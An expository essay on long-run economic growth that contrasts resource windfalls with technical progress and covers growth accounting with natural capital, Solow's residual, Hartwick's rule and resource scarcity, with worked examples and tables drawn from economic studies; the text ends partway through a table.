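# Resource Windfalls and Technological Progress as Sources of Long-Run Economic Growth

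## What productive capacity is and what can raise it

Economic growth is a rise over time in the goods and services an economy produces. An economy can grow because it has more to work with, such as workers, machines, farmland or oil. It can also grow because people have learned to do more with what they already had. Economists distinguish these two sources because the gains from each develop differently after they occur.

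Two countries might each produce 10 percent more than they did a few years ago for different reasons. In one, drillers struck oil. In the other, factories learned a better process that gets more goods from the same workers, machines and materials. Sensible forecasts for the two would differ. The oil country is selling off a stock, so its output will eventually fall back unless it finds more oil or invests the proceeds in something else. The factory country can use its process indefinitely and in every new factory it builds, and firms elsewhere can copy it.

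Neither country is yet growing faster year after year. A single better process raises output once, just as a single oil field does. A continuing supply of better processes could keep output rising, and that possibility is the main reason to distinguish the two cases. Macmillan's *What About Natural Resources?*, a passage from an economics textbook, compares two real countries. When it was written, Kuwait and Germany had about the same output per person, Kuwait's from oil and Germany's from manufacturing.

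### The production function

An economy's productive capacity is the most it can produce with its present labour, capital, natural resources and know-how. Output can fall below capacity, as in a recession, and a recovery then raises output without raising capacity.

UNCTAD, the United Nations' trade and development body, acknowledges in its *Statistical Guidelines for Measuring Productive Capacities* (2025) that no definition of the term is universally accepted. Its own definition is broader than the one used here and includes the capabilities of firms and the links between them. UNCTAD also asks whether untapped oil or unfarmed fertile land counts as capacity. Under the narrower definition, these resources count if the economy could use them with its current equipment and skills.

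Economists describe capacity with a production function, a rule that gives the output obtainable from any combination of inputs. In words: output depends on how much capital, labour and nature people have to work with, and on how well they know how to combine them. In symbols:

Y = A·F(K, L, N)

Y is output. K is physical capital (buildings, machines, roads), and L is labour, which many economists adjust for skill. N is natural capital (land, minerals, fossil fuels, forests and other natural assets used in production). A is know-how, which multiplies everything else. The oil strike raised N, and the better process raised A.

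F needs a definite shape before anyone can calculate with it. Manning and Barbier (2024), in *Natural capital and aggregate income growth*, use a common one:

Y = A·L^α·N^δ·K^(1−α−δ)

The exponents set how strongly output responds to each input, so 1 percent more natural capital raises output by roughly δ percent. Because the exponents add up to one, doubling all three inputs doubles output. If δ were 0.2, for example, the country would need about 61 percent more natural capital to raise output by 10 percent through nature alone, or a 10 percent rise in A to do it through know-how alone.

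Many economists leave out N, largely because good data on resource stocks and the income they earn are scarce. Manning and Barbier point out that growth accounting, the method of dividing growth among its sources, then wrongly attributes nature's contribution to machines, workers or know-how.

### Windfalls, rents and new knowledge

A resource windfall is a gain in natural capital, or in its price, that did not come from the economy's own saving or invention. A country that discovers gas under its seabed has had a windfall, but one that saved for twenty years to build power stations has not, even if both end up with the same amount of energy.

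Resource rent is the income a natural resource earns above the full cost of extracting it. Suppose a barrel of oil sells for $70. Wages and materials cost $25, wear on the rig costs $10, and the money tied up in the rig could have earned $5 elsewhere. The resource rent is the remaining $30. The OECD's *Valuation of natural resources*, a chapter of guidance for national statisticians, recommends this kind of subtraction, including the $5, because money invested in a rig can't be put to other uses. Resource rent is different from what the driller pays the landowner. If the government owns the oil and charges a royalty of $18, the driller keeps the other $12. According to the OECD, fees and royalties are often less than the whole rent because governments set them with investment and jobs in mind.

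Technical change is new knowledge that lets the same inputs produce more or better output. Romer (1990), in *Endogenous Technological Change*, describes it as an improvement in the instructions for combining raw materials. Romer's example is iron oxide, whose only visual use a century earlier was as a pigment. By 1990, better instructions let manufacturers coat plastic tape with the same material to make videocassettes.

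Instructions, unlike materials, are nonrival, meaning that any number of people can use them at once without using them up. Only one refinery can burn a given barrel of oil, but every refinery can adopt the same better way of cracking oil. Romer distinguishes such instructions from skills. The ability to add is a kind of knowledge, but it belongs to a particular person who can only be in one place at a time, and teaching a second person costs as much as teaching the first. Copying a blueprint, by contrast, costs almost nothing compared with drawing it up.

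Romer illustrates the consequence for the production function with a disk-drive factory. Engineers spend 10,000 hours designing a 20-megabyte drive, and a $10 million plant with 100 workers then makes 100,000 of them a year. To double output, the firm builds a second plant and hires another 100 workers, but it can reuse the design. If the firm had also doubled the engineering to 20,000 hours and designed a 30-megabyte drive that the same plant could make, two plants would produce three times the original storage from twice the inputs. Doubling the rival inputs therefore doubles output, and doubling the knowledge as well more than doubles it. This argument doesn't apply to oil, because a second plant that burns oil needs its own supply.

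### Level effects and growth effects

A level effect raises output to a higher path once without changing its long-run growth rate, while a growth effect raises the long-run rate itself. *On the Mechanics of Economic Development* (Lucas, 1988), to which this distinction was central, gives thrift as an example of a level effect. In the standard growth model, a society that saves more ends up richer than one that saves less, but it does not grow faster in the long run.

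A growth effect would occur if a country reorganised its research so well that know-how improved faster every year from then on, raising growth from 2 percent a year to 2.5 percent. A neighbour that stayed at 2 percent but got a one-time boost of 10 percent would be ahead for about twenty years. After a century, the first country would be 63 percent above its old path, while the neighbour would still be 10 percent above its own.

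Level effects and growth effects can be very hard to tell apart in the short run, because level effects often arrive slowly. Lucas considers a reform that removes an inefficiency worth 5 percent of output, which he calls enormous. If the gain is spread over ten years, it adds half a percentage point a year to growth and then stops. In year six the economy would still be growing faster than before the reform, and the growth rate alone would not show that the increase was temporary.

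Economists also disagree about which events belong in which category. Lucas argues that removing trade barriers has a level effect in the standard model, though he admits that the rapid growth of several countries that opened up to trade is a puzzle for that model. In Romer's model, access to a larger market makes new designs more profitable, so more people go into research and the growth rate rises. The category therefore depends partly on whether the theory allows an event to change how quickly people produce new knowledge.

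### Discoveries, price rises and access

People use "windfall" for at least three different events, and they affect the production function differently.

A discovery adds to N. Once the wells are running, the economy can physically produce more, and the gain lasts until the field is empty.

A rise in export prices adds to a country's income but not to its physical output. Suppose a country exports 1,000 barrels of oil at $50 each and spends the $50,000 on two imported cars. If the price of oil doubles, the same barrels buy four cars. The country's people are better off, although they have produced no more than before. If the price falls back to $50, they can buy only two cars again.

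Kehoe and Ruhl (2007), in *Are Shocks to the Terms of Trade Shocks to Productivity?*, show that an improvement in the terms of trade (the price of exports relative to imports) acts like a productivity gain for consumption but not for measured output. Foreign trade resembles a machine that turns exports into imports, and better terms of trade allow the same exports to buy more imports, as a better machine would. In their basic model, firms buy an imported input until the last unit adds just as much to output as it costs. Call the current import price p, the price at which statisticians value imports p₀, and the quantity imported m. When p changes slightly, real GDP (output valued at constant prices) changes by (p − p₀) times the resulting change in m. Statisticians now update p₀ regularly, which keeps it close to p, so the effect is close to zero. Total factor productivity (TFP), which is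 output per unit of all measured inputs combined, does not change either. The gain appears instead in measures of real income, which track what a country's output can buy.

A high oil price can raise physical output by leading people to drill more wells or work longer hours, but the increase comes from added inputs. Productivity in the United States and Mexico has tended to fall when imports became more expensive. The simple theory does not predict this, and Kehoe and Ruhl leave it as an open puzzle.

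The remaining kind of windfall is access to resources in another country's territory. Countries can gain access through trade, as when a country without oil imports it, or through conquest. An importer has to give up exports in exchange, so it gains only the difference between the oil's value to it and the price it pays. A conqueror takes the resource without paying its former owners, so much of its gain is their loss. Either way, the new supply lasts only as long as the trade route stays open or the occupation continues. For the world as a whole, a discovery adds capacity, a price rise mostly moves income from buyers to sellers, and access adds capacity only to the extent that the resource is put to better use.

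### Telling a resource from a technology

Four marks separate the oil field from the better process.

People find natural resources, but they have to create technologies, which takes time and usually money. National accounting rules reflect this difference. The OECD chapter *Measuring natural resources* classifies coal and oil as "non-produced" assets, so accountants record a new deposit as a change in the stock of assets, not as part of that year's production. The United Nations' *SEEA Central Framework*, the standard for environmental accounts, likewise treats discoveries as additions to the stock and extraction as a reduction.

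Romer's distinction between rival resources and nonrival technologies probably matters most, because it explains why a laboratory discovery can raise output in a million workplaces, while a deposit found under the seabed is a fixed quantity that has to be shared out.

Natural resources tend to run down as they are used, while technologies tend to last. A better engineering principle may replace an older one, but use doesn't wear it out. The 2025 edition of the System of National Accounts, the international rulebook for measuring economies, now reflects this difference by treating the depletion of natural resources as a cost of production, as the OECD explains. Net domestic product subtracts this cost, but gross domestic product does not. The two countries with equal 10 percent gains would therefore look the same on the gross measure, but the oil country would have gained less on the net measure.

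Finally, the owner of a resource can keep others out and collect the rent, such as the $30 a barrel from an oil field, but technology spreads by copying. A firm with a better process has an advantage only until its competitors work out how to do the same. After that, much of the benefit reaches customers through lower prices.

Real cases often mix these marks. An orchard is a natural resource, but somebody planted it. Wind does not run out, but good sites for turbines are limited, and a permit holder can earn rent on one. The size of an oil reserve depends partly on geology, but the OECD notes that it also depends on whether people have the technology and legal permission to extract the oil, and whether the price makes extraction worthwhile. A new drilling technique can therefore increase N even if nobody finds more oil.

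Technologies can also resemble resources. A patent or software encryption lets an inventor exclude others for a while and earn income that closely resembles rent. Romer argues that privately funded invention requires some power to exclude, because a firm that had to sell at the bare cost of production could never recover what it spent on the design. Skills are also a mixture, since people create them deliberately, but they are rival and are lost when their owners die. In cases like these, it is more useful to consider each mark separately than to argue over a single label.

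Automation, the switch of a task from human labour to machines or software, is one of the harder cases to classify, and artificial intelligence is its newest form. Automation may resemble the oil field, a large addition to an economy's resources that raises output once, or it may be more like the better process, and perhaps even help find the next one faster.

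## Measuring how much growth comes from resources and how much from technology

In growth accounting, economists measure how fast output and each input grew, weight each input's growth by the input's importance, and subtract the weighted sum from output growth. The remainder is growth in total factor productivity (TFP), which they often treat as a measure of technical progress.

Economists estimate technology's contribution by subtracting the contribution of inputs from total growth, so the result depends on which inputs they count and how well they measure them. If they leave out natural resources, as many do, they can mistake an oil boom for faster technological progress and the decline of oil fields for a halt in progress.

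### From the production function to growth accounts

Consider first an economy that uses only labour and capital, so that Y = A·F(K, L). Over a short period, its output can grow because labour, capital or know-how grows:

gY = eL·gL + eK·gK + gA

Here g means the growth rate of the variable that follows it. eL is the percentage by which output rises when labour rises by 1 percent and nothing else changes, and eK is the equivalent for capital. Statistical offices publish figures for output, labour and capital, but nobody can observe eL or eK directly, because in a real economy one input never changes while everything else stays constant.

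Robert Solow found a way around this problem in 1957, as Hulten (2001), in *Total Factor Productivity*, explains. Suppose that firms hire workers until the last hour of work adds just as much to revenue as it costs in wages. The wage then equals the value of what an extra hour produces. If w is the wage and p is the price of output:

eL = (extra output per extra hour)·(L/Y) = (w/p)·(L/Y) = wL/pY = sL

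The last term, sL, is labour's factor share, the fraction of total income that goes to workers. If workers receive 60 percent of income, 1 percent more labour should raise output by about 0.6 percent. The same reasoning applies to capital, so economists can replace both unknowns with figures from the national accounts:

gA = gY − sL·gL − sK·gK

Suppose labour's share of income is 0.6 and capital's is 0.4. If labour grows by 1 percent, capital by 3 percent and output by 3 percent, then total factor productivity (TFP) grows by 3 − (0.6 × 1) − (0.4 × 3) = 1.2 percent.

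The method works only if the price of each input reflects what it adds to output. A firm with little competition can charge more than its last unit costs to make, and its wage bill then understates labour's effect on output. Hulten sees no way to fix this within Solow's approach. For simplicity, many economists also assume that all income not paid in wages comes from machines and buildings. In a country with a lot of oil, this wrongly includes the income from oil.

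### Solow's remainder and the attempt to explain it

Solow wanted to explain output per hour of work. Because the two shares add up to one, subtracting the growth of hours from both sides gives:

gY − gL = sK·(gK − gL) + gA

The term gK − gL is capital deepening, the growth in capital per hour worked. Output per hour in the United States roughly doubled between 1909 and 1949. Solow attributed about one-eighth of the increase to capital deepening and the rest to technical change.

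"Technical change" was a broad label, however, covering anything that raised output without raising measured hours or capital, including better schooling. Moses Abramovitz, who had found a similarly large remainder, called it "a measure of our ignorance" in 1956.

In *The Explanation of Productivity Change*, Jorgenson and Griliches (1967) hypothesized that total factor productivity growth would almost disappear if economists measured outputs and inputs accurately. They started with conventional figures for the US private economy from 1945 to 1965 and corrected them one step at a time.

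| Correction, added to those above it | TFP growth, percent a year | Share of output growth explained by inputs, percent |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1.60 | 52.4 |
| Combine goods and inputs by weighted growth rates | 1.49 | 54.3 |
| Correct the prices of investment goods | 1.41 | 61.0 |
| Adjust for how intensively people and machines worked | 0.96 | 71.6 |
| Weight types of capital by their rental value | 0.58 | 82.7 |
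| Weight workers by schooling and pay | 0.10 | 96.7 |

The price correction fixed a mistake in valuing new structures, which was that statisticians had tracked the cost of builders' wages and materials instead of the price of finished structures. In highway construction, these input costs rose by about two-thirds between 1947 and 1959, while the price of the finished work rose by only 22 percent. Statisticians therefore underestimated how much the country had built. This understated both output and the stock of capital, with a larger effect on capital.

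Rental values matter because a dollar's worth of trucks provides more service in a year than a dollar's worth of warehouses. Trucks wear out sooner, so they have to earn back their price faster. When firms shift spending from buildings to equipment, the services they get from capital grow faster than the capital stock. Labour is adjusted for schooling in a similar way. In Jorgenson and Griliches's figures for men in 1959, an hour of a college graduate's work was worth about 50 percent more than an hour of a high-school graduate's, so a better-educated workforce counted as more labour.

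The adjustment for intensity of use was much less reliable. Jorgenson and Griliches used data on electric motors in factories to estimate how many more hours machines were running, then assumed the same trend for capital everywhere else, including shops and offices. They called their treatment of utilisation the study's most serious weakness. Their result also depended on the period studied. From 1953 to 1965, the same corrections left TFP growing by 0.72 percent a year, with inputs explaining 79 percent of growth.

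In 1969 the economist Edward Denison published a critique of Jorgenson and Griliches's study, and the journal's editors noted that the disagreement could have far-reaching implications for growth policy. If inputs explained nearly everything, a country could grow faster only by saving more, training more people or working longer. Denison traced part of the gap between his results and theirs to the choice of years and part to the electric motors. According to Hulten, with both differences removed, the growth that inputs left unexplained was far from zero. *The Evolution of the Measurement of Productivity* (Ramey, 2021) recounts that Jorgenson and Griliches later revised their study and gave productivity a much larger role. The argument over how to measure capital continued.

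The near-zero result therefore looks wrong, but Jorgenson and Griliches were right that a crude count of workers and machines overstates TFP growth. They considered new knowledge important, but thought that people mostly pay for it, as they pay for other investments.

The figures for labour and capital already include researchers' wages and laboratory buildings. Hulten explains that if research benefited society only as much as it benefited whoever paid for it, measured inputs would account for its whole effect. TFP includes only the extra benefit, such as the gain to firms that copy an idea without paying for it. TFP growth can therefore be smaller than the full contribution of technical change, even with perfect data.

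### Adding natural resources

Natural capital enters the accounts in the same way as the other inputs:

gY = sL·gL + sK·gK + sN·gN + gA

The term gN is the growth in natural resource use, measured, for example, in barrels extracted each year. The weight sN is resource rent as a share of total income.

Now suppose an economist leaves out resources and treats all non-wage income as income from produced capital. Oil rents end up in capital's share, so capital gets a weight of sK + sN. Measured TFP growth is then:

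gY − sL·gL − (sK + sN)·gK = gA + sN·(gN − gK)

Leaving out the resource adds sN·gN to measured TFP growth, and giving capital too much weight subtracts sN·gK, so the total error is sN·(gN − gK). Measured TFP growth is therefore too high when resource use grows faster than capital, too low when it grows more slowly, and correct when the two grow at the same rate.

The table below shows an economy with shares of 0.5 for labour, 0.3 for produced capital and 0.2 for natural resources. Labour grows by 1 percent a year, capital by 3 percent and true TFP by 1.6 percent. Only the growth of extraction differs between the columns.

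| Percentage points a year | Extraction up 10 percent | Extraction steady | Extraction down 5 percent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Labour | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Produced capital | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| Natural resources | 2.0 | 0.0 | −1.0 |
| True TFP | 1.6 | 1.6 | 1.6 |
| **Output growth** | **5.0** | **3.0** | **2.0** |
| **Conventional TFP growth** | **3.0** | **1.0** | **0.0** |

Firms learn at the same pace in all three cases, but an economist using the conventional method would estimate that productivity grew almost twice as fast as it really did during the boom and stopped growing during the decline. Even with steady extraction, the method underestimates TFP growth by 0.6 percentage points because it attributes more growth to capital than capital produced.

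Manning and Barbier derive the same formula and apply it to 99 countries between 2001 and 2015. Produced capital usually grew faster than natural capital in their data, so leaving out natural capital made TFP growth look too low more often than too high.

### Where the missing rents go

This seems to conflict with the OECD's *Environmentally Adjusted Multifactor Productivity*, a 2026 chapter on adding resources and pollution to growth accounts. According to the chapter, standard methods attribute natural resources' contribution "entirely to productivity gains". In the boom above, that would put all 2.0 points into TFP growth, which would then be measured at 3.6 percent instead of 3.0.

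In standard accounts the weights have to add up to one, so economists who drop natural resources must reassign the resource weight of 0.2 to the other inputs. A reading of 3.6 would be right if they left the other weights at 0.5 and 0.3, but those add up to only 0.8.

In *Productivity Measurement with Natural Capital*, Brandt, Schreyer and Zipperer (2013) describe two ways economists treat resource rents. Where data are scarce, economists count all non-wage income as capital's, which produces the error derived earlier. Where data are better, as in the OECD's productivity database, they estimate the cost of capital directly from its rate of return, its depreciation and the price of new equipment. They then assign the rents to neither input and weight labour and capital by their shares of the remaining costs. In the example, the weights become 0.625 for labour and 0.375 for capital.

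With these weights, labour and capital together grow by gZ = 1.75 percent a year. The error in TFP growth is then sN·(gN − gZ), so conventionally measured TFP growth is 3.25 percent in the boom and 0.25 percent in the decline.

The OECD is therefore right that the omitted resource term falls into TFP, but its remark leaves out the offset from the inflated weights on the other inputs. When extraction is steady, for example, resources contribute nothing to growth, yet these weights still make conventional TFP growth too low by 0.6 points with one method and 0.35 with the other.

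### What the estimates show

Brandt and colleagues calculated corrected TFP growth for 23 OECD countries, Russia and South Africa. They measured natural capital by the yearly extraction of 14 fuels and minerals and weighted each by its rent. The figures below are yearly averages from about 1986 to 2008, or from the mid-1990s for Chile and Russia.

| Country | GDP growth, percent | Contribution of resources, percentage points | Conventional TFP growth, percent | Corrected TFP growth, percent |
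|---|---|---|---|---|
| Norway | 2.64 | 0.46 | 1.18 | 1.02 |
| Australia | 3.34 | 0.15 | 0.92 | 0.88 |
| United Kingdom | 2.68 | −0.04 | 1.26 | 1.33 |
| United States | 2.84 | −0.01 | 1.03 | 1.05 |
| Chile | 4.09 | 0.14 | 0.90 | 1.10 |
| Russia | 4.53 | 0.27 | 2.21 | 2.50 |

Most of the corrections are small. British and American oil and gas production was falling, so TFP had grown slightly faster than the conventional figures showed. More surprisingly, the correction also raises TFP growth in Chile and Russia, where one might expect resource booms to have inflated the conventional figures. Brandt and colleagues explain that booms often increase investment, and the stock of machines and buildings can grow even faster than extraction.

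The average error over a long period can be smaller than the errors within it. Norway's resource rents averaged 17 percent of total costs, and its extraction grew about 3.5 percentage points a year faster than its other inputs. Those averages alone would imply cutting TFP growth by about 0.6 points, but the actual correction was only 0.16 points. Extraction grew quickly until 2000, then fell while high oil prices gave it more weight. Conventional TFP growth was therefore too high in the earlier years and too low in the later ones, and much of the error cancelled out.

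Small contributions can also add up over time. Brandt and colleagues considered a scenario for Chile in which copper production grows until 2020, levels off and starts to decline after 2030. If copper rents stayed at their high post-2005 share of GDP, GDP in 2060 might be 20 percent below the baseline projection. They meant this as an illustration, since new deposits and mining techniques could change the outcome. But copper's contribution to growth had already disappeared by 2005–08, as ores became poorer and reserves harder to reach.

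I would not generalise from these small corrections to the main oil exporters.

None of the 25 countries was in the Middle East or North Africa, where Manning and Barbier put oil's average share of income at 23 percent. With a share that large, a gap of 10 percentage points between the growth of extraction and the growth of capital would shift measured TFP growth by 2.3 points. The estimates also depend on which resources are counted. Manning and Barbier also count farmland, pasture and timberland, and they find that natural capital earned about 9 percent of income in developing countries and 5 percent in developed ones.

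The OECD's 2026 chapter covers 49 countries from 1996 to 2018 and uses a much longer list of 25 natural inputs, including cropland, wild fisheries and the flood protection that mangroves provide. TFP accounted for about half of growth in OECD countries and about a third in five partner economies: Brazil, China, India, Indonesia and South Africa. Its share ranged from more than 75 percent in Latvia, Japan and Slovenia to less than 15 percent in Brazil, Indonesia and Türkiye.

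Natural capital accounted for about 5.4 percent of growth in Australia and 3 percent in Chile. If Australia's output grew by 3 percent a year, natural capital would have contributed about 0.16 percentage points of that growth. The figures from Brandt and colleagues imply similar shares, 4.5 percent for Australia and 3.4 percent for Chile, although the two studies cover different years and resources.

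The OECD's TFP shares call for more caution because the chapter also adjusts output for 12 greenhouse gases and air pollutants, so a country that cuts its emissions is credited with extra growth. Of the 33 countries that cut emissions, 32 were OECD members, so cleaner production probably explains part of the members' lead over the partner economies. Pollution has no market price, and the OECD estimates its cost with a regression that includes the effect of emissions on GDP but leaves out the reverse effect. The chapter also uses a simplified measure of produced capital, so its results are not directly comparable with ordinary TFP figures.

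### Pricing resources and recording depletion

All these estimates depend on the weight sN, and therefore on resource rents. Brandt and colleagues use the unit rent, the rent on a single barrel or tonne, because an owner who sells a barrel today can't sell it later. If owners time their extraction to earn the most over the life of the field, the value they give up by extracting one more barrel equals its price minus the cost of extracting it.

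Data on the cost of extracting the last barrel are hard to find, so the World Bank, which supplied the figures, uses the average cost instead. If oil sells for $70 a barrel and extraction costs $40 on average but $55 for the last and most difficult barrel, using the average gives a rent of $30 instead of the correct $15. Cost estimates can also be out of date. The World Bank had assumed that copper-mining costs rose in line with manufacturing prices, but figures from Chile's copper commission showed them rising much faster in the 2000s. Brandt and colleagues switched to the Chilean cost trend for their projections.

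Economists also disagree about which quantity to measure. Brandt and colleagues count what a country extracts each year, while Manning and Barbier count the stock that remains. If a country pumps the same amount of oil each year, equal to one-twentieth of its initial reserves, and finds no more, its natural input is constant by the first measure but falls by 5 percent in the first year by the second. The middle and right-hand columns of the worked example differ for this reason.

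Better data may come from the 2025 System of National Accounts (SNA), which treats depletion as a cost of production. Under the 2008 edition, statisticians recorded depletion only as a change in a country's balance sheet. A country with a GDP of $100 billion, $15 billion of wear on its buildings and equipment, and $10 billion of depletion would have a net domestic product of $85 billion under the old rules and $75 billion under the new ones.

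Growth accounts usually start from GDP, so the change does not directly alter them. The OECD expects the benefit to come from better estimates of the quantities and prices of resources. The new rules divide the value of a deposit between its legal owner and the company extracting it, according to how they share the rent. If the government owns the deposit and collects $18 of a $30 rent, it records 60 percent of the deposit's value as its own. The rules also add wind, solar and hydro resources to the accounts as assets.

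### What growth accounting leaves open

Even with good resource data, TFP growth is still whatever growth economists could not assign to something else. Hulten describes a study by Prucha and Nadiri of the US electrical machinery industry, where TFP grew by 1.99 percent a year between 1960 and 1980. They attributed 35 percent of that growth to technical innovation, 42 percent to producing on a larger scale and 21 percent to the costs of adjusting inputs, so most of it did not come from new technology. TFP also tends to fall in recessions, as it did in 2008–09, which is hard to explain as a loss of technology. The OECD recommends averaging TFP growth over at least one full business cycle.

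An input's contribution in the accounts also does not show what caused the growth. If oil revenue pays for a railway, economists record the railway under capital, even if nobody would have built it without the oil. If a new drilling technique opens up an oil field, they record the extra oil under natural resources rather than technology. Brandt and colleagues think these indirect effects are often larger than the direct contribution.

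Their comparison of Russia and Australia shows that much of the change in growth during a resource boom can appear outside the resource term. When Russia's boom intensified after 2003, capital, TFP and GDP all grew faster. In Australia, capital also grew faster, but TFP growth slowed so much that GDP growth fell. We can't determine from the accounts whether the boom caused either change. For the same reason, a small rent share for British coal would not show how Britain would have developed without it.

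Growth accounting also measures changes, so a resource that a country uses at a constant rate contributes nothing to measured growth. This is true of a state that has pumped the same amount of oil every year for decades, even if oil pays for most of what its people consume. Under the 2025 SNA, the same state would record a large depletion cost every year. Both entries are correct, because the oil keeps output high without making it grow, and each year less of it is left.

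## Why a resource gain raises output once while technical progress can keep raising it

Workers have to share a fixed amount of land or oil, but they can all use the same idea. Natural resources are also only one of several inputs, so a large increase in them raises output fairly little. We can combine these two facts in a simple growth model to get a formula for long-run growth.

### The long-run growth formula

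Let α be the exponent on capital and β the exponent on natural resources:

Y = A·K^α·N^β·L^(1−α−β)

If the workforce grows at the same rate as the population, n, output grows at

gY = gA + α·gK + β·gN + (1−α−β)·n

In the long run, capital cannot grow at a rate of its own. People pay for new capital out of output, so if they invest a constant fraction of it, capital and output eventually grow at the same rate. Replacing gK with gY gives

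(1−α)·gY = gA + β·gN + (1−α−β)·n

Subtracting (1−α)·n from both sides and dividing by 1−α gives the growth of output per worker:

gY − n = (gA + β·gN − β·n)/(1−α)

Technical progress counts in full, while growth in resource use counts only in proportion to β. Population growth subtracts β·n because more workers share the same land and minerals. Dividing by 1−α makes every effect larger, since an economy that produces more also invests more.

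Suppose α is 0.3, β is 0.1 and the population is constant. If the country doubles all the natural resources it uses, output rises at first by a factor of 2^0.1, or about 7 percent. The country invests part of the extra output in more machines and buildings, which eventually brings the total gain to a factor of 2^(0.1/0.7), or about 10 percent. Growth then returns to its old rate.

Technical progress of 1 percent a year raises output per worker by about 1.4 percent a year in the same economy. This growth matches the gain from the doubled resources in about seven years. After 50 years output per worker has doubled, and after a century it is about four times its starting level. To get the same growth from resources alone, the country would have to double its resource use every seven years, and after a century it would be using roughly 20,000 times as much.

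A larger β makes the windfall bigger, but it is still temporary. If β is 23 percent, the share that Manning and Barbier estimated for oil in the Middle East and North Africa, doubling resource use would raise output once, by about 26 percent.

### Resources that run down

The example assumes that the extra resources stay in use forever, as land might. Oil does not. Suppose a country extracts a constant fraction μ of its remaining reserves each year, so that extraction falls at the rate μ. Setting gN to −μ gives

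gY − n = (gA − β·(n + μ))/(1−α)

Groth (2015) derives this formula in the lecture notes *Natural resources and economic growth* and shows that growth requires the rate of technical progress, gA, to exceed β·(n + μ). If β is 0.1, population growth (n) is 1 percent a year and depletion (μ) is 2 percent a year, technical progress must exceed 0.3 percent a year. With technical progress of 1 percent a year, output per worker grows by 1.0 percent a year instead of 1.4 percent.

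A country can make μ very small by extracting slowly, but this leaves less to use now. The condition then approaches gA/n > β, so the ratio of technical progress to population growth must exceed the resource share. The condition goes back to *Growth with Exhaustible Natural Resources* (Stiglitz 1974). Stiglitz was one of several economists responding to predictions that the world would soon run out of materials. The best known came from *The Limits to Growth* (1972), whose computer model showed industrial output collapsing within about a century. Nordhaus (1992) points out in *Lethal Model 2* that this model ruled out continuing technical progress.

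A new discovery still has only a level effect here. If reserves double and the country keeps extracting the same fraction, it has twice as much oil to use in every future year. Output is eventually about 10 percent higher than it would have been, but its long-run growth rate does not change.

However, a policy that permanently lowers the extraction rate, μ, raises long-run growth. Stiglitz also found that efficient economies that depend on exhaustible resources can keep growing at different rates if their saving rates differ. Saving can therefore affect long-run growth in this model, whereas in the standard model it affects only the level of output.

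### Hartwick's rule

Without technical progress, the formula gives steadily falling output per worker. But it assumes a constant depletion rate, and an economy can do better by slowing its extraction over time and building up capital. Robert Solow showed in 1974 that consumption could then stay constant forever, provided capital's exponent is larger than the resource's, the population is constant and capital does not wear out.

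Hartwick (1976), in *Intergenerational Equity and the Investing of Rents from Exhaustible Resources*, found that a society on an efficient path keeps consumption per head constant if it invests exactly its current resource rents. This saving policy is Hartwick's rule, and the same production function shows how it works.

With β at 0.1, resource rents are 10 percent of output, so the society invests 10 percent and consumes the rest. Suppose it starts with capital worth three years of output. After 30 years, its capital has doubled. Because capital's exponent is three times the resource's, doubling capital makes up for a fall in resource use to one-eighth of its original level. Extraction keeps shrinking, and its total over all future time equals 15 years of use at the starting rate, so a reserve of that size can support today's output forever. If β were larger than α, extraction would fall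 too slowly, and any finite reserve would run out.

The rule of investing resource rents keeps consumption constant, so it turns a temporary income into a permanent one without producing growth. If machines wear out, a society has to replace them before it counts any investment towards the rule, and if its population is growing, it has to invest more than its rents. An economy that invests this year's rents may still be consuming at an unsustainable level, because it can follow the rule for a while on a path that it will have to abandon.

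Economists have since extended the idea from oil and machines to everything that helps people produce. Pindyck (2024), in *Population, Productivity, and Sustainable Consumption*, describes the resulting test, which requires that a measure of wealth including capital, skills, natural resources and technological knowledge never decline. Groth reports that Kenneth Arrow and colleagues applied a test of this kind to the United States, China, Brazil, India and Venezuela for 1995–2000, and that all five passed. Pindyck notes that such studies typically treat future growth in productivity and resources as known, which is a strong assumption for a country that depends on oil.

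### Whether capital can replace resources

The calculation for the 15-year reserve depends on how easily capital can replace oil. Economists measure this with the elasticity of substitution, the percentage by which firms raise their ratio of capital to resources when resources become 1 percent more expensive relative to capital. The production function used so far has an elasticity of one, which means that production always needs some oil, but output per barrel can rise without limit given enough capital.

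If the elasticity of substitution between capital and oil is above one, the economy could eventually do without oil. If it is below one, output per barrel has a ceiling, so accumulating capital cannot stop output from falling towards zero as the oil runs out. Only technical progress that makes each barrel produce more can prevent this. Groth gives the example of power stations, which burned nearly seven pounds of coal per kilowatt-hour in 1900 and less than one pound by the 1960s.

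In a chapter of *Scarcity and Growth Reconsidered* (1979), edited by V. Kerry Smith, Joseph Stiglitz used income shares to look for evidence of how easily other inputs can replace a scarce one. If substitution were difficult, the owners of an increasingly scarce input should collect a rising share of income. Land's share had once been as high as 50 percent, but it fell even as the number of people per acre rose. This could mean that substitution was easy or that technical progress had in effect multiplied the land, and we cannot tell which from the income share alone. Stiglitz also acknowledged that the long-run outcome depends on the elasticity of substitution when very little of the resource is left, which nobody has observed.

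Prices support the same conclusion for most of the period Nordhaus examined. Petroleum and coal prices fell at least fivefold relative to American wages between 1880 and 1970. Farmland prices fell 0.8 percent a year relative to wages from 1890, although the decline ended around 1940. Most minerals stopped getting cheaper around 1970, and timber had become more expensive.

Other economists reject the whole approach. Nicholas Georgescu-Roegen, replying to Stiglitz in the same volume, argued that the problem of resources concerns the entire future, so models that cover only a few decades do not address the main question. Naudé (2026), in *To Infinity and Beyond! Anthropocentric Stories of Innovation and Growth*, similarly argues that current growth theory assumes everything has a substitute and neglects energy. Naudé cites a calculation that if energy use kept growing at 2.3 percent a year,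 its waste heat would boil the surface of the Earth in about 400 years, even if all the energy were renewable.

I think the calculation is a good argument against endless growth in energy use, but it limits output only if a dollar's worth of output must always use some minimum amount of energy. Groth accepts that physical growth must end and treats long-run growth as rising quality, as with faster computers, but adds that non-renewable resources would eventually have to become dispensable. Whether they can is an engineering question about the distant future that growth theory does not answer.

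### How much finite resources cost growth

The question is easier to quantify over the next few decades. Nordhaus started with a version of the formula that separates land, which is fixed, from materials that run down. If each has an exponent of 0.1, population grows by 1 percent a year and resource use falls by 0.5 percent a year, output per head grows as long as technical progress exceeds 0.25 percent a year. Technical progress in developed countries had been 1 to 2 percent a year.

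Nordhaus then estimated the cost of scarcity sector by sector. For energy, for example, he compared a world with actual energy supplies to one with unlimited fuel at the current price.

| Source of scarcity | Reduction in world output in 2050, percent | Reduction in growth, 1980–2050, percentage points a year |
|---|---|---|
| Energy fuels | 10.3 | 0.155 |
| Other minerals | 2.0 | 0.029 |
| Land | 3.6 | 0.052 |
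| Greenhouse warming | 2.0 | 0.029 |
| Local pollution | 3.0 | 0.044 |
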